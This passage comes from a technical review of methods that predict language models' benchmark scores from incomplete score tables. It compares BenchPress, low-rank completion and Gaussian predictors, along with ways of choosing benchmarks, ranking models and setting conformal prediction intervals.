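Zeng and Papailiopoulos combined twelve prediction methods with seven scales (the unchanged scores and the six transformations described earlier). Including the different settings of each method, they tested 329 configurations. They tested each one with ten random seeds, dividing the scores into three folds for each seed. They describe hiding half of each model's scores, but three folds would normally hide a third at a time, so the exact share is unclear.

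These are the results on the logit scale, with nested selection:

| Method | MedAPE | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| ModelReg | 7.75% | 72% |
| BenchPress | 7.77% | 100% |
| BenchReg | 7.95% | 79% |
| Soft-Impute, rank 2 | 8.49% | 100% |
| Nearest models | 9.40% | 100% |
| Small neural network | 9.65% | 100% |
| Non-negative factorisation | 10.12% | 100% |
| Nuclear-norm minimisation | 10.97% | 100% |
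| Nearest benchmarks | 11.15% | 100% |
| Model mean | 11.83% | 100% |
| Probabilistic matrix factorisation | 13.07% | 100% |
| Benchmark mean | 15.56% | 100% |

BenchPress had a MedAE of 4.63 score points, compared with 4.69 for the two regression methods, 5.10 for Soft-Impute and 10.04 for the benchmark mean. It was the most accurate method with full coverage. The regressions were about as accurate on the scores they predicted, but they made no prediction for more than a fifth of the hidden scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose BenchPress mainly for its coverage, and it also had the lowest validation error of the full-coverage configurations.

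Nearly half of BenchPress's improvement over the benchmark mean comes from using each model's average score. Replacing the benchmark mean with the model mean lowers the MedAPE by 3.7 percentage points, and adding two factors lowers it by another 4.1, so comparing BenchPress only with the benchmark mean would overstate what the factors contribute.

The choice of scale mattered less than the choice of method. BenchPress's method had almost the same error with probit (7.80%) as with logit, and an error of 8.00% with ranks. Square roots, logarithms and arcsinh did worse than leaving the scores unchanged.

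In the lower half of the table, probabilistic matrix factorisation did worse than the model mean, even though its formula is the BenchPress formula without offsets. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tuned its number of factors but not the strength of its penalty, so better tuning might improve its result. The top configurations differ by only a few hundredths of a point and have no reported intervals, so their exact order means little.

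### Results on other tables

The same method also worked on tables that other groups had compiled. Zeng and Papailiopoulos applied their filter to HELM and Every Eval Ever, hid part of each model's row, and compared BenchPress with each benchmark's median score:

| Table | BenchPress MedAE | Benchmark median MedAE | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 2.87 | 4.12 | 30% |
| Every Eval Ever | 2.89 | 7.00 | 59% |

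On HELM, the benchmark median is typically only 4.12 points off, so there is less left to predict. The lower errors on these tables therefore do not mean that BenchPress captures more of the differences between models than it does on its own table. The percentage error on HELM is 10.7%, higher than in the main test, which suggests that many HELM scores are low.

These two comparisons show that the scores contain information beyond benchmark averages, but they include no regressions or neighbour methods, so they don't show that factors are the best way to use it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos provide a stronger check in the August 2026 update of the BenchPress table, for which they reran all 329 configurations on 129 models and 253 benchmarks. BenchPress had the lowest MedAE, at 4.43 points. The best regression had a MedAE of 4.49 points and made predictions for 79% of the hidden scores. By MedAPE,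 BenchPress came sixth with 7.7%, just behind five versions of BenchReg that left about a fifth of the cells blank.

### Low-rank completion against the Gaussian predictor

The twelve methods did not include the Gaussian predictor. Smola compared it with the original Soft-Impute and with Hard-Impute, the version that Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested, again predicting held-out models from five benchmarks. The R-squared values were:

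| Table | Gaussian | Soft-Impute | Hard-Impute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 0.919 | 0.792 | 0.900 |
| Text-embedding tasks | 0.767 | 0.691 | 0.716 |
| Pooled leaderboards | 0.614 | 0.448 | 0.564 |
| Earlier BenchPress table | 0.053 | 0.179 | 0.022 |

Neither form of low-rank completion was significantly better than the Gaussian predictor on any table. Soft-Impute was significantly worse on the first three tables, and Hard-Impute was significantly worse on MMLU. Smola tested these differences over 50 splits of the models. Because the splits share most of their training models, he used intervals 2.6 times as wide as those for independent splits.

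Smola chose the five benchmarks using the same correlation matrix as the Gaussian predictor, which might have favoured that predictor. But the Gaussian predictor also did better on the first three tables when the five benchmarks were chosen at random. On MMLU, for example, it scored 0.890 to Hard-Impute's 0.866.

On the sparse BenchPress table, Soft-Impute's lead of 0.126 has a 95% interval from −0.102 to 0.354, so it is unclear which method is better. How the correlations are estimated may matter just as much. Replacing EM with pairwise correlations raised the Gaussian predictor's R-squared from 0.053 to 0.291, though the increase was not significant either.

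Results for MatrixFormer, the network trained on synthetic tables, differ in a similar way between full and sparse tables. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* compares it with kernel ridge regression on the benchmark correlations, which uses the same formula as the Gaussian predictor. With 15 known benchmarks, MatrixFormer had a higher R-squared than kernel ridge regression on the pooled leaderboards and the BenchPress table, but a lower one on MMLU and the text-embedding tasks.

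These results fit the expectation that extra structure helps most when the correlations are hard to estimate. They do not settle whether BenchPress is better than the Gaussian predictor, because Smola's low-rank methods lack BenchPress's model offsets and had only five scores per model. The Gaussian predictor is the stronger baseline for a nearly full table on present evidence, while BenchPress has the better record on sparse tables. Showing that the factors are the reason for that record would require a direct comparison on the same hidden scores.

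## Predicting a new model from a few of its scores

People often want predictions for a new model with few or no scores. If it has none, the penalty sets all its factors to zero, so its predicted score on each benchmark is that benchmark's average. This is the cold start problem from the first section. Running a few benchmarks on the new model avoids this problem, but someone has to choose how many and which ones.

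### What each score adds

The loadings come from earlier models, so finding a new model's factors takes only the small ridge regression that alternating least squares runs for each model. Suppose there are two code benchmarks and two mathematics benchmarks. The first factor, general ability, has a loading of 0.8 on all four. The second, a lean towards code, has a loading of +0.5 on the code benchmarks and −0.5 on the mathematics benchmarks. Both factors have a variance of 1 across models, and the noise variance is 0.11, which is also the ridge penalty λ.

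The new model scores 1.0 on Code 1. Either high general ability or a lean towards code could explain this, so the regression gives some credit to each, with factors of 0.8 and 0.5. The prediction is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.89 on Code 2 and 0.64 − 0.25 = 0.39 on Maths 2. The model next scores 0.2 on Maths 1, which changes the factors to 0.69 and 0.66. The table gives each prediction with the standard deviation of its error:

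| Known scores | Code 2 | Maths 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 ± 1.00 | 0 ± 1.00 |
| Code 1 | 0.89 ± 0.46 | 0.39 ± 0.92 |
| Code 1 and Maths 1 | 0.88 ± 0.45 | 0.22 ± 0.45 |

The second score barely affects the prediction for Code 2 but halves the uncertainty for Maths 2. If the second score had come from another code benchmark, the standard deviation for Maths 2 would have stayed at about 0.92.

Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues prove a related general result in *Certifiable Evaluation*. If a table has r factors, no set of fewer than r benchmarks can give useful guarantees about tasks a new model has not taken. Predictions from fewer benchmarks can still be right on average, but only if the new model resembles the earlier ones.

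BenchPress's model offset completely absorbs a single known score, so the factors affect its predictions only once a second score is known.

### The release-date test

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress on 27 models, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1. They chose this period, and required more than 20 known scores per model, before looking at any errors. For each model, they fitted BenchPress to models with an earlier release date, revealed a few of the new model's scores at random and predicted the others. DeepSeek-R1 had 23 earlier models to learn from, and GPT-5.1 had 59. These are the medians across the 27 models:

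| Scores revealed | MedAE | MedAPE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 | 15.57% |
| 5 | 4.83 | 8.40% |
| 10 | 2.57 | 5.02% |

The test filters models by date but apparently does not filter scores by date. The training table could therefore include an older model's score on a benchmark released after the cutoff, even though nobody could have used that score then. In a similar test on Epoch AI's table, Smola removed every benchmark that came out on or after the cutoff date.

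A bigger problem is that the error measure includes the revealed scores and counts each of them as an error of zero. Suppose a model has 30 scores and the test reveals 10. The median of the 30 errors lies between the 15th and 16th smallest. The ten zeros come first, so this is between the fifth and sixth smallest of the 20 errors on hidden scores, or about their lower quartile. With n scores and k revealed, the reported median falls at roughly this fraction of the way through the sorted errors on hidden scores:

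(n/2 − k)/(n − k).

For a model with 30 scores, the fraction is 48% with one score revealed, 40% with five and 25% with ten. So the reported error would fall even if the predictions did not improve.

The effect is largest for models with few scores. Grok 3 Beta has 21, so revealing ten leaves 11 hidden, and the median of all 21 errors is the smallest error on a hidden score. Its reported MedAE is 0.5 points. Grouping the 27 models by their number of scores shows the same pattern:

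| Scores revealed | 12 models with 30 scores or fewer | 15 models with more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 3.7 |

With one score revealed, the first group's error is 15% lower than the second's. With ten, it is 59% lower.

We can roughly undo the effect. The median model in the test has 34 scores. If its errors were normally distributed, the reported figures would correspond to median errors of about 9.5, 6.0 and 4.6 points on the hidden scores alone. These are only estimates, because the real errors have heavier tails. The estimates suggest that the first five scores help a great deal and the next five help much less than the reported drop from 4.83 to 2.57 implies. The reported figures describe the accuracy of a full list of scores, including the measured ones, but a user deciding whether to trust a prediction needs the error on the hidden scores.

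### Choosing benchmarks with a greedy search

The release-date test revealed scores at random, but a developer can choose which benchmarks to run. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used a greedy search to choose them. Starting with no benchmarks, they repeatedly added the one that lowered the overall MedAE the most. To measure this error, they treated each of the 84 models in turn as new, kept only its scores on the selected benchmarks, and predicted its other scores using the full rows of the other models.

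| Candidates | First five benchmarks selected | MedAE |
|---|---|---|
| All 133 | GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.93 |
| 25 cheap ones | GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot, MATH-500, AIME 2026 | 4.55 |

Most of these benchmarks test reasoning, mathematics or code. Restricting the search to cheap benchmarks worsens the result by only 0.62 points, because several of the most informative ones are cheap to run.

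A greedy search can miss the best combination, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tried all 53,130 sets of five cheap benchmarks. The best set had an error of 4.47 points, slightly below the greedy set's 4.55. The two sets share only three benchmarks, so several different sets seem to work about equally well. For the unrestricted search, they tried every set of five from the 30 most promising candidates, and the best was the set that the greedy search had already found.

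These checks show that the greedy sets are close to the best for this table, but not how well they would work for other models, because the same scores were used to choose the sets and to calculate the reported error. Some benchmarks will have looked useful partly by chance. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn against reading the figures as estimates for new models, and advise repeating the search whenever the table changes.

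Scores on the selected benchmarks again count as zero error. The effect is smaller here, since five benchmarks can have at most 420 of the table's 2,604 scores. If they had all 420, the reported median would be at about the 40th percentile of the errors on the other scores. The 3.93 figure is also not comparable with BenchPress's main result of 4.63, because the main test hides scores from every model at once.

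### Coverage and information

Smola chose benchmarks using one group of models and measured the errors on another. He compared seven ways of choosing them on eleven score tables, always with the Gaussian predictor, so that differences in accuracy came from the choice of benchmarks. Four of the methods add one benchmark at a time to increase a particular quantity:

- Explained variance is the share of each benchmark's variance that the selected benchmarks jointly predict, added up over all benchmarks. If the estimated correlations were exact, the set with the highest explained variance would also have the highest R-squared on the other benchmarks.
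- Facility location gives each benchmark its correlation with the most similar selected benchmark, counting negative correlations as zero, and adds these up. The name comes from the problem of placing facilities so that every customer has one nearby.
- Entropy measures how uncertain the selected scores are as a group. After the first pick, maximising it means adding the benchmark that the selected ones predict worst.
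- Mutual information measures how much the selected scores reveal about the remaining ones.

Entropy and mutual information come from research on where to place sensors. Smola took facility location from *Coresets Before Score Sets* (Yao, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which mainly uses it to choose individual test questions by the similarity of their text.

Suppose a suite has three chemistry tests that correlate at 0.95 with one another, two code tests that correlate at 0.8, and an outlier that correlates with nothing. Each chemistry test has a correlation of 0.3 with each code test. After selecting one chemistry test, the options for the second pick are:

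| Candidate | Gain in explained variance | Gain in facility location | Variance still unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another chemistry test | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| A code test | 1.46 | 1.20 | 0.91 |
| The outlier | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Explained variance and facility location both favour a code test, which also helps predict the other code test. Entropy depends only on the last column, so it favours the outlier, which doesn't help predict the other tests.

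Mutual information may first pick a benchmark that predicts the others poorly, because it chooses the one that all the others together predict best. On Smola's pooled leaderboards, the usual first pick was Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat test graded by a language model. Based on the estimated correlations, the other benchmarks explain 95% of its variance, but it alone predicted them with an R-squared of only 0.170. MMLU's astronomy questions, the usual first pick under explained variance, had an R-squared of 0.533.

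Both information measures also count reductions in uncertainty proportionally. Halving a benchmark's unexplained variance from 0.02 to 0.01 counts as much as halving another's from 0.8 to 0.4, though the second removes 40 times as much squared error.

With five benchmarks selected, the R-squared values on held-out models were:

| Table | Explained variance | Facility location | Entropy | Mutual information | Random choice |
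|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 0.920 | 0.919 | 0.913 | 0.906 | 0.890 |
| Text-embedding tasks | 0.790 | 0.767 | 0.746 | 0.767 | 0.744 |
| Pooled leaderboards | 0.593 | 0.614 | 0.503 | 0.465 | 0.563 |
| Earlier BenchPress table | −0.085 | 0.053 | −0.300 | −0.059 | 0.120 |

Smola compared the methods in 32 settings, choosing three, five or ten benchmarks from each of the eleven tables where possible. Facility location significantly beat entropy in 15 settings, mutual information in 15 and random choice in 16, and was never significantly worse than any of them. Explained variance significantly beat facility location in six settings, but by at most 0.005. Some of the tables overlap, so the 32 results are not independent. An earlier version of Smola's paper recommended mutual information because it seemed to beat entropy for small sets. He withdrew the recommendation after finding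 that all benchmarks tie for entropy's first pick and that rounding errors had been breaking the tie.

Choosing benchmarks carefully matters most when only a few can be run. On the text-embedding tasks, facility location beat random choice by 0.157 with one benchmark and by 0.023 with five. *SimBA*, which also looks for small representative sets, reached its target of 95% coverage with just one MMLU subset. This is consistent with Smola's R-squared of 0.860 from a single MMLU subject.

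In Smola's test on the earlier BenchPress table, no method of choosing benchmarks was significantly better than random choice, however many were chosen. This matters for the greedy sets above because Zeng and Papailiopoulos's selection rule becomes explained variance with the Gaussian predictor. Smola's result shows that such a table may have too few shared scores to identify the best benchmarks. It does not refute the greedy sets, because his table was smaller and his predictor was different. The greedy sets' advantage over random ones still needs to be tested on models that were not used to choose them.

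Karuturi and colleagues also maximise a determinant, as in entropy-based selection, but they compute it from the benchmarks' factor loadings. An outlier with zero loadings adds nothing to this determinant, so their method avoids the main mistake of selecting by entropy. On a table of 157 models and 86 tasks, its prediction intervals were half as wide as those from a random choice of tasks. They estimated that this table had a rank of eight rather than two, so by their theorem five benchmarks would be too few for a guarantee.

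Benchmarks also differ in length. MMLU subjects have between 100 and 1,534 questions, so Smola modified facility location to pick the benchmark with the largest gain per question. With a budget of 1% of all MMLU questions, this gave an R-squared of 0.836, compared with 0.373 when he ignored length. Taking the shortest subjects first did almost as well, and slightly better with budgets of 2% to 5%.

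### Do the choices work for later models?

A developer chooses benchmarks now in order to test models that do not exist yet. Smola therefore chose five benchmarks using older models and predicted the scores of newer ones:

| Table | Older and newer models | Explained variance | Facility location | Entropy | Mutual information | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Lite | 30, 61 | 0.581 | 0.718 | 0.581 | 0.509 | 0.382 |
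| Text-embedding tasks | 263, 57 | 0.727 | 0.734 | 0.674 | 0.457 | 0.647 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard 2, from January 2025 | 2,593, 1,888 | 0.723 | 0.736 | 0.690 | 0.706 | 0.655 |
| Epoch AI, from July 2024 | 83, 194 | 0.286 | 0.882 | 0.891 | 0.329 | 0.588 |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | 194, 83 | 0.719 | 0.441 | 0.356 | 0.359 | 0.410 |

Facility location performed well on the first three tables, but the ranking of the methods on Epoch AI's table changed with the cutoff date. This is partly because each method was evaluated only on the new models with a score on at least one of its selected benchmarks. At the July 2024 cutoff, there were 65 such models for facility location and 12 for explained variance.

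These R-squared values can also make a method look better than it is, because they compare its errors with those of always guessing the older models' average. If every new model scores far above that average, a method that predicts high scores for all of them gets a high R-squared, even if it cannot tell them apart. With the new models' own average as the baseline, facility location's R-squared on HELM Lite falls from 0.718 to 0.371, though it is still the best method there. On Epoch AI's table at the January 2025 cutoff, no method's R-squared stays above zero. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* also finds that predictions get much worse for models stronger than any in the training data.

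The chosen benchmarks can also be less useful for predicting new kinds of benchmark. In Smola's test, which held out one group of benchmarks at a time, they predicted the held-out type of text-embedding task no better than a random set did. Including that type among the prediction targets when choosing the set, but not allowing it to be selected, raised the R-squared from 0.668 to 0.707. It is therefore worth choosing the set again once a few models have scores on a new kind of benchmark.

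### Ranking models

Many users only want to know which of two models is better at a task. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used the predictions from their main BenchPress test to complete each benchmark's ranking, keeping the true scores wherever these were visible. They then checked every pair of models in which at least one score was a prediction. The accuracy figures are medians across benchmarks:

| True gap between the two models | Pairs in the right order | Number of pairs |
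|---|---|---|
| Any, except ties | 83.8% | 589,830 |
| At least 1 point | 86.3% | 561,283 |
| At least 2 points | 88.0% | 531,498 |
| At least 5 points | 92.1% | 454,090 |

Guessing would get half of the pairs right. About 23% of the pairs are less than five points apart. Subtracting the last row from the first suggests that BenchPress orders only about 56% of these correctly. This estimate is rough because it treats medians as overall averages, but it means the predictions are little help in telling which of two similar models is better.

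A user also cannot look up the true gap, since one or both scores are missing. If BenchPress predicts 70 for one model and 64 for another, the true scores may be much closer, so the 92.1% does not apply to every predicted lead of five points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos do not report accuracy by predicted gap, which a user would need.

Their main test hides only part of each model's row. In a separate test that is closer to predicting a new model, they chose benchmarks to rank models correctly, and again evaluated those benchmarks on the same table. For pairs of models at least five points apart, GPQA Diamond alone gave 78.9% accuracy. Five benchmarks raised this to 86.3%, and ten raised it to 88.9%. With only cheap benchmarks, the figures were 84.5% for five and 86.2% for ten.

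Finding the best models is harder than ordering a typical pair, because the top models often have similar scores. In the main test, the predicted top 10% on a benchmark contained 72.4% of the true top 10%, and the predicted top 30% contained 83.9% of the true top 30%. A company choosing among many models could use the predictions to drop those that are far behind, but it should run the benchmark on the leading candidates before picking one.

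## Where the predictions fail and how their error is estimated

### Models stronger than any in the table

A new model is often stronger than every model already in the table. Its predicted scores then depend on loadings estimated entirely from weaker models, and can be far off.

The clearest evidence comes from attempts to predict a model's score on a benchmark from its answers to 50 of the questions. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* tested its 11 methods on at least 84 models per benchmark. In one test, the researchers fitted each method to a random three-quarters of the models and predicted the rest. In another, they fitted it to the weaker half of the models and predicted the strongest 30%. These are the average errors for four of the methods, in percentage points:

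| Method | Random models | Stronger models | Stronger models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Low-rank completion | 3.7 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
| Corrected average | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The plain average ignores all other models, so it is about equally accurate whether the new models resemble the old ones or are stronger. Regression and low-rank completion beat it in the first case but have about three times its error in the second. The corrected average uses predictions only to adjust the plain average. With 50 questions, the corrected average was the only method that beat the plain average overall when predicting stronger models.

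Quadrupling the number of questions lowers the regression's error only from 13.6 to 11.1 points, so unlucky samples cannot be the main cause. A likely cause is that weak models' answers contain no information about the hardest questions. Suppose half of a benchmark's questions are too hard for any earlier model to answer. Since every earlier model failed them, the regression gives them no weight and predicts that a model's total score is half its success rate on the easier questions. If a new model answers all the easier questions and 60% of the hard ones, its true score is 80%. The regression predicts 50% however large the sample, while the plain average would be close to 80%.

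The researchers also measured how similar each new model's answers were to those of the earlier models, corrected for chance agreement. For example, two models that each answer 80% of questions correctly would agree on 68% of them by chance (64% both right and 4% both wrong). If they agree on 84%, their similarity is (84 − 68)/(100 − 68) = 0.5. For nearly every method except the plain average, errors were larger for models with low similarity to the earlier ones.

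One remedy is to run more questions. For stronger models, a plain average of twice as many questions beats every other method, with an error of 3.1 points against 4.0 for the corrected average. For models that resemble the earlier ones, regression on 50 questions is more accurate than a plain average of 100, with an error of 2.9 points against 3.3. The paper concludes that the larger sample is best for these models too, but its own average errors do not support this.

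The same mechanism applies to whole benchmarks. The low-rank method in the table is matrix completion with questions as columns, and a benchmark on which all earlier models scored near zero is like the hard questions in the example. The failure may be smaller for most new releases, because they make a smaller jump than the one from the weaker half of models to the strongest 30%.

The plain average over a random sample of a benchmark's questions is an unbiased estimate of the score on that benchmark. There is no equally safe alternative when nobody has run any of the target benchmark. For example, scores on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro do not come from a random sample of SWE-bench Verified questions.

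Two tests on whole benchmarks suggest that newer models' scores can be hard to predict from older models' scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos split their 84 models into thirds by release date and predicted the newest third from three known scores each. BenchPress had significantly larger errors when fitted to the oldest third than when fitted to the middle third. Zhao and colleagues added seven newer models to their vision-language table. With 20% of the new models' scores known, basic probabilistic matrix factorisation (PMF) had a root mean squared error of 0.326, worse than the 0.303 for a mixture of simple averages. With half of the scores known, PMF had the lower error, at 0.265 compared with 0.311. New datasets were easier to predict than new models, and PMF was more accurate than the averages on them even with 20% of the scores known.

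### What makes a score hard to predict

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 16 possible influences on BenchPress's accuracy. For some, they checked whether a property of the benchmarks or models correlated with the error. For others, they removed data from the table and compared the errors before and after. Eight influences were statistically significant for both MedAE and MedAPE, even after a correction for running 32 tests:

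| Errors are larger when | How they tested it |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's scores are widely spread | Correlation with the error |
| Few models have a score on the benchmark | Removed three-quarters of its training scores |
| No other benchmark correlates closely with it | Removed benchmarks with a correlation of at least 0.85 |
| The model is not a reasoning model | Correlation with the error |
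| The model's scores are low | Correlation with the error |
| No other model has a similar pattern of scores | Removed models with a correlation of at least 0.95 |
| The model has few known scores | Hid three-quarters of its scores instead of half |
| The training models are old | Fitted to the oldest third instead of the middle third |

Some of these effects overlap. Non-reasoning models tend to be older and weaker, and each test covers only one influence, so it is unclear which property matters. The effect of spread is partly arithmetic, because if every model scores between 60 and 65 on a benchmark, any guess in that range is within 5 points.

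Models stronger than those in the training data are hard to predict because the table has no comparable models. This is consistent with high-scoring models being easier to predict in the test of score level, since that test leaves other strong models in the table.

Removing all benchmarks in the same category did not significantly change BenchPress's prediction error, and neither did removing all models from the same developer. Zeng and Papailiopoulos conclude that BenchPress relies on similar patterns of scores, whoever made the model. The evidence on developers is weak, because the p-value for median absolute percentage error (MedAPE) was 0.011, just above their threshold of 0.01. A slightly larger table of scores might have shown a significant difference.

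The prediction error for the least predictable model is about 40 times that for the most predictable. But most models are fairly predictable, and 74 of the 84 have a median absolute percentage error (MedAPE) below 15%.

### Benchmarks that few others predict

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also looked for the best single predictor of each benchmark. These five had the weakest correlations with their best predictors:

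| Benchmark | What it tests | Best predictor | Correlation | MedAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (OLMES suite) | Safe behaviour | HumanEval | 0.62 | 5.81 |
| MRCR v1 | Retrieval from long conversations | SimpleQA | 0.68 | 4.86 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | GraphWalks | −0.79 | 2.75 |
| OmniDocBench 1.5 | Reading documents | GDPval | 0.82 | 2.42 |
| ComplexFuncBench | Multi-step use of software functions | tau-bench Airline | 0.85 | 11.41 |

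The errors come from a regression on the one predictor, not from BenchPress. Correlation is a poor guide to accuracy in points. ComplexFuncBench has the strongest positive correlation but by far the largest error. OmniDocBench has the smallest error in points, but its median percentage error is 132%, so many of its scores must be very low.

The other benchmarks look much more predictable, with a median best correlation of 0.97 across the table. Much of this apparent predictability could be chance, because a pair of benchmarks needed only five models in common and each benchmark had many candidate predictors. HealthBench's negative correlation could also be chance, since there is no obvious reason why models that are better at tracing links in a graph would give worse medical advice.

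There is reason to expect poor predictions for the safety suite, MRCR v1 and OmniDocBench, because they are among the five benchmarks with the smallest loadings on the general component of the completed BenchPress table. A model's overall strength is therefore less useful for predicting its scores on them than on most other benchmarks.

A low-rank model also fails when a single ability changes on its own. Suppose a developer trains a new version of a model to refuse harmful requests, which raises its safety score by 20 points and leaves its other scores the same. If the safety score is hidden, the prediction uses only the unchanged scores, so it stays the same and misses the whole improvement. Extra factors would not help, because they depend on the same unchanged scores.

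A known safety score can distort the other predictions. Suppose a one-factor model without offsets predicts scores for an AI model that is average on four benchmarks with loadings of 0.8 and two standard deviations above average on safety, which has a loading of 0.4. With λ = 0.1, the estimated factor is 0.8/2.82 = 0.28. This raises the predicted score on another benchmark with a loading of 0.8 by 0.23 standard deviations, although the AI model is above average only on safety.

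Predictions also fail when a model has memorised the answers to one test. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore distinguish between being able to predict a benchmark's scores and not needing the benchmark. Running a benchmark can reveal particular failures or suggest that the model has already seen the test. A measured score far above its prediction is a good reason to check whether it has.

### Estimating the error of a single prediction

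BenchPress's MedAE of 4.63 points describes a typical hidden score, but a user needs to know how far to trust one particular prediction. Zeng and Papailiopoulos estimate this in four steps:

1. Predict the cell with BenchPress, with two other penalty strengths, and with 12 other methods that fill every cell. Measure how much the predictions disagree.
2. Record how much support the table provides. This includes the number of scores for the model and the benchmark, the spread of the benchmark's scores, and the strongest correlations with other models and benchmarks.
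3. Fit a small neural network to other hidden scores, so that it predicts the size of BenchPress's error from these measurements. Its output is the cell's risk score.
4. Rank the predictions by risk score, and keep the safest.

Accuracy improves steadily as the selection gets stricter:

| Predictions kept | MedAE |
|---|---|
| All | 4.63 |
| Safest 60% | 3.10 |
| Safest 40% | 2.51 |
| Safest 20% | 1.83 |

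The risk scores therefore work for ranking predictions. The 1.83 figure is harder to interpret, because the spread of a benchmark's scores is one of the inputs to the risk scores. Some cells may count as safe because all models score about the same on a benchmark, in which case guessing the benchmark's average would also work well. Zeng and Papailiopoulos do not report the error of that guess on the same cells.

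Disagreement among methods can miss errors too, because nine of the 12 other methods are also low-rank models and all 12 use the same table. If a model's safety score has changed independently of its other scores, the methods will tend to make the same wrong prediction.

### From risk scores to intervals

Zeng and Papailiopoulos turn the risk scores into intervals with a conformal method, which relies on past errors instead of assuming a particular distribution. For a 90% interval, they divide each error on the other hidden scores by its risk score and find the value that 90% of these ratios do not exceed. They multiply the new cell's risk score by that value and extend the interval that far on each side of the prediction. If the value is 3, a prediction of 70 with a risk score of 4 gets an interval from 58 to 82.

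If the new cell is like the earlier hidden ones, its ratio has about a 90% chance of falling below the chosen value, in which case the interval contains the true score. The 90% is an average over many cells, so intervals for some kinds of benchmark may miss the true score more often. The 90% rate also may not hold for cells that developers left blank, or for a model stronger than any in the table.

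The intervals are wide. The table compares them with the widths one would expect if BenchPress's errors followed a normal distribution with the same median size of 4.63 points:

| Intended share of true scores inside | Actual width | Width with normal errors |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 19.6 | 17.6 |
| 90% | 27.0 | 22.6 |
| 95% | 35.4 | 26.9 |

The difference grows towards the bottom of the table because BenchPress makes very large errors more often than it would if its errors were normally distributed. A 90% interval around a prediction of 70 would typically run from 56.5 to 83.5. That may be precise enough to rule out a weak model but not to choose between two good ones.

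Most of the information about how wide the prediction intervals should be comes from the disagreement between methods. Disagreement alone gives 90% intervals 27.4 points wide, and adding the measures of support narrows them by less than half a point.

Knowing more scores on the target benchmark narrows the prediction intervals, with diminishing returns. For each of 23 well-covered benchmarks, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid most of the models' scores and revealed a few at a time. The median width of an 80% interval was 32.3 points with five scores revealed, 25.3 with ten, and 23.0 with twenty. At each step, the intervals contained almost exactly 80% of the hidden scores.

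### Choosing the next test by its uncertainty

Zhao and colleagues use a sampling method that draws many predictions for each cell, and the spread of these draws shows how uncertain the predicted score is. Suppose the draws for one cell are mostly between 62 and 66, while those for another range from 44 to 84. Both might average 64, but measuring the second cell would remove more uncertainty.

Zhao and colleagues used the standard deviation across the draws to decide which tests to run next. They began with 20% of their table known, kept another 20% for checking the predictions, and treated the remaining 60% as tests they could run. In each round they revealed the scores with the largest standard deviation, then refitted the model. This reduced the error on the checking set faster than revealing scores at random, especially in the early rounds. Scores with a larger standard deviation also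 tended to have larger prediction errors.

The most uncertain cell may be less useful to measure than others, because it can belong to an unusual benchmark whose score reveals little about the rest. Selection by entropy has the same problem. The draws also all assume that a few factors explain the table, so their spread shows only how uncertain the factors are under that assumption, and they can agree closely on a wrong score if it is false. Conformal intervals have the advantage that their width is based on actual errors.

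Predictions can also supplement a partial test. Zhao and colleagues sampled 10% of the questions in each dataset and compared four estimates of a model's accuracy. The root mean squared error was 15.2 points for the sample alone, 7.4 for factorisation alone and 8.5 for a simple average of the two. Giving factorisation more weight where its draws agreed reduced the error to 6.9. However, where the draws agree on a wrong prediction, this weighting still pulls the estimate away from the truth.

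### Correcting a sample without adding bias

Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues (2026), in *CollabEval*, combine a sample with low-rank predictions in a way that avoids this problem. Their table has models as rows and the individual prompts of one benchmark as columns. Older models have scores on many prompts, and the new model has scores on a random sample. The low-rank model predicts the new model's score on every prompt, including those in the sample. The estimate of its average score is

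sample average − (average prediction on the sample − average prediction on all prompts).

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 prompts and the new model scores 62% on a sample of 100. The predictions average 58% on the sample and 55% on all 1,000 prompts. This suggests the sample is 3 points easier than the full benchmark, so the model's estimated score on the full benchmark is 62 − 3 = 59%.

Suppose that every prediction is 20 points too low. The two averages become 38% and 35%, their difference is still 3 points, and the estimate is still 59%. Other kinds of error do not cancel exactly in a single sample, but because the sample is random, the term in brackets is zero on average, whatever the predictions are. Poor predictions can therefore make the estimate less precise, but they do not bias it. Statisticians call a quantity used in this way a control variate.

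The argument requires predictions that do not depend on the scores they are meant to correct. Otherwise, the low-rank model could reproduce the sampled scores, noise included, and look more accurate than it is. Fisch and colleagues therefore divide the sampled prompts into groups and predict the new models' scores on each group from a fit that excludes those scores.

They also multiply the term in brackets by a weight that they estimate from the data. If the predictions are useless, the weight is close to zero and the estimate is just the sample average. With the best weight, a sample of n prompts out of N gives

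variance = variance of the sample average × (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N)),

where ρ is the correlation between the predicted and actual scores across prompts. With ρ = 0.63 and a tenth of the prompts sampled, the variance falls by 36% and the confidence interval becomes 20% narrower.

Fisch and colleagues found gains of about this size on five benchmarks, including MMLU and SWE-bench. When the sample was small, intervals for a model's average score were more than 20% narrower on average and contained the true value about 90% of the time, as intended. Simply filling in the missing scores with predictions gave intervals that missed the true value too often. Using only the weakest older models reduced the benefit, but the estimates remained more precise than the sample average.

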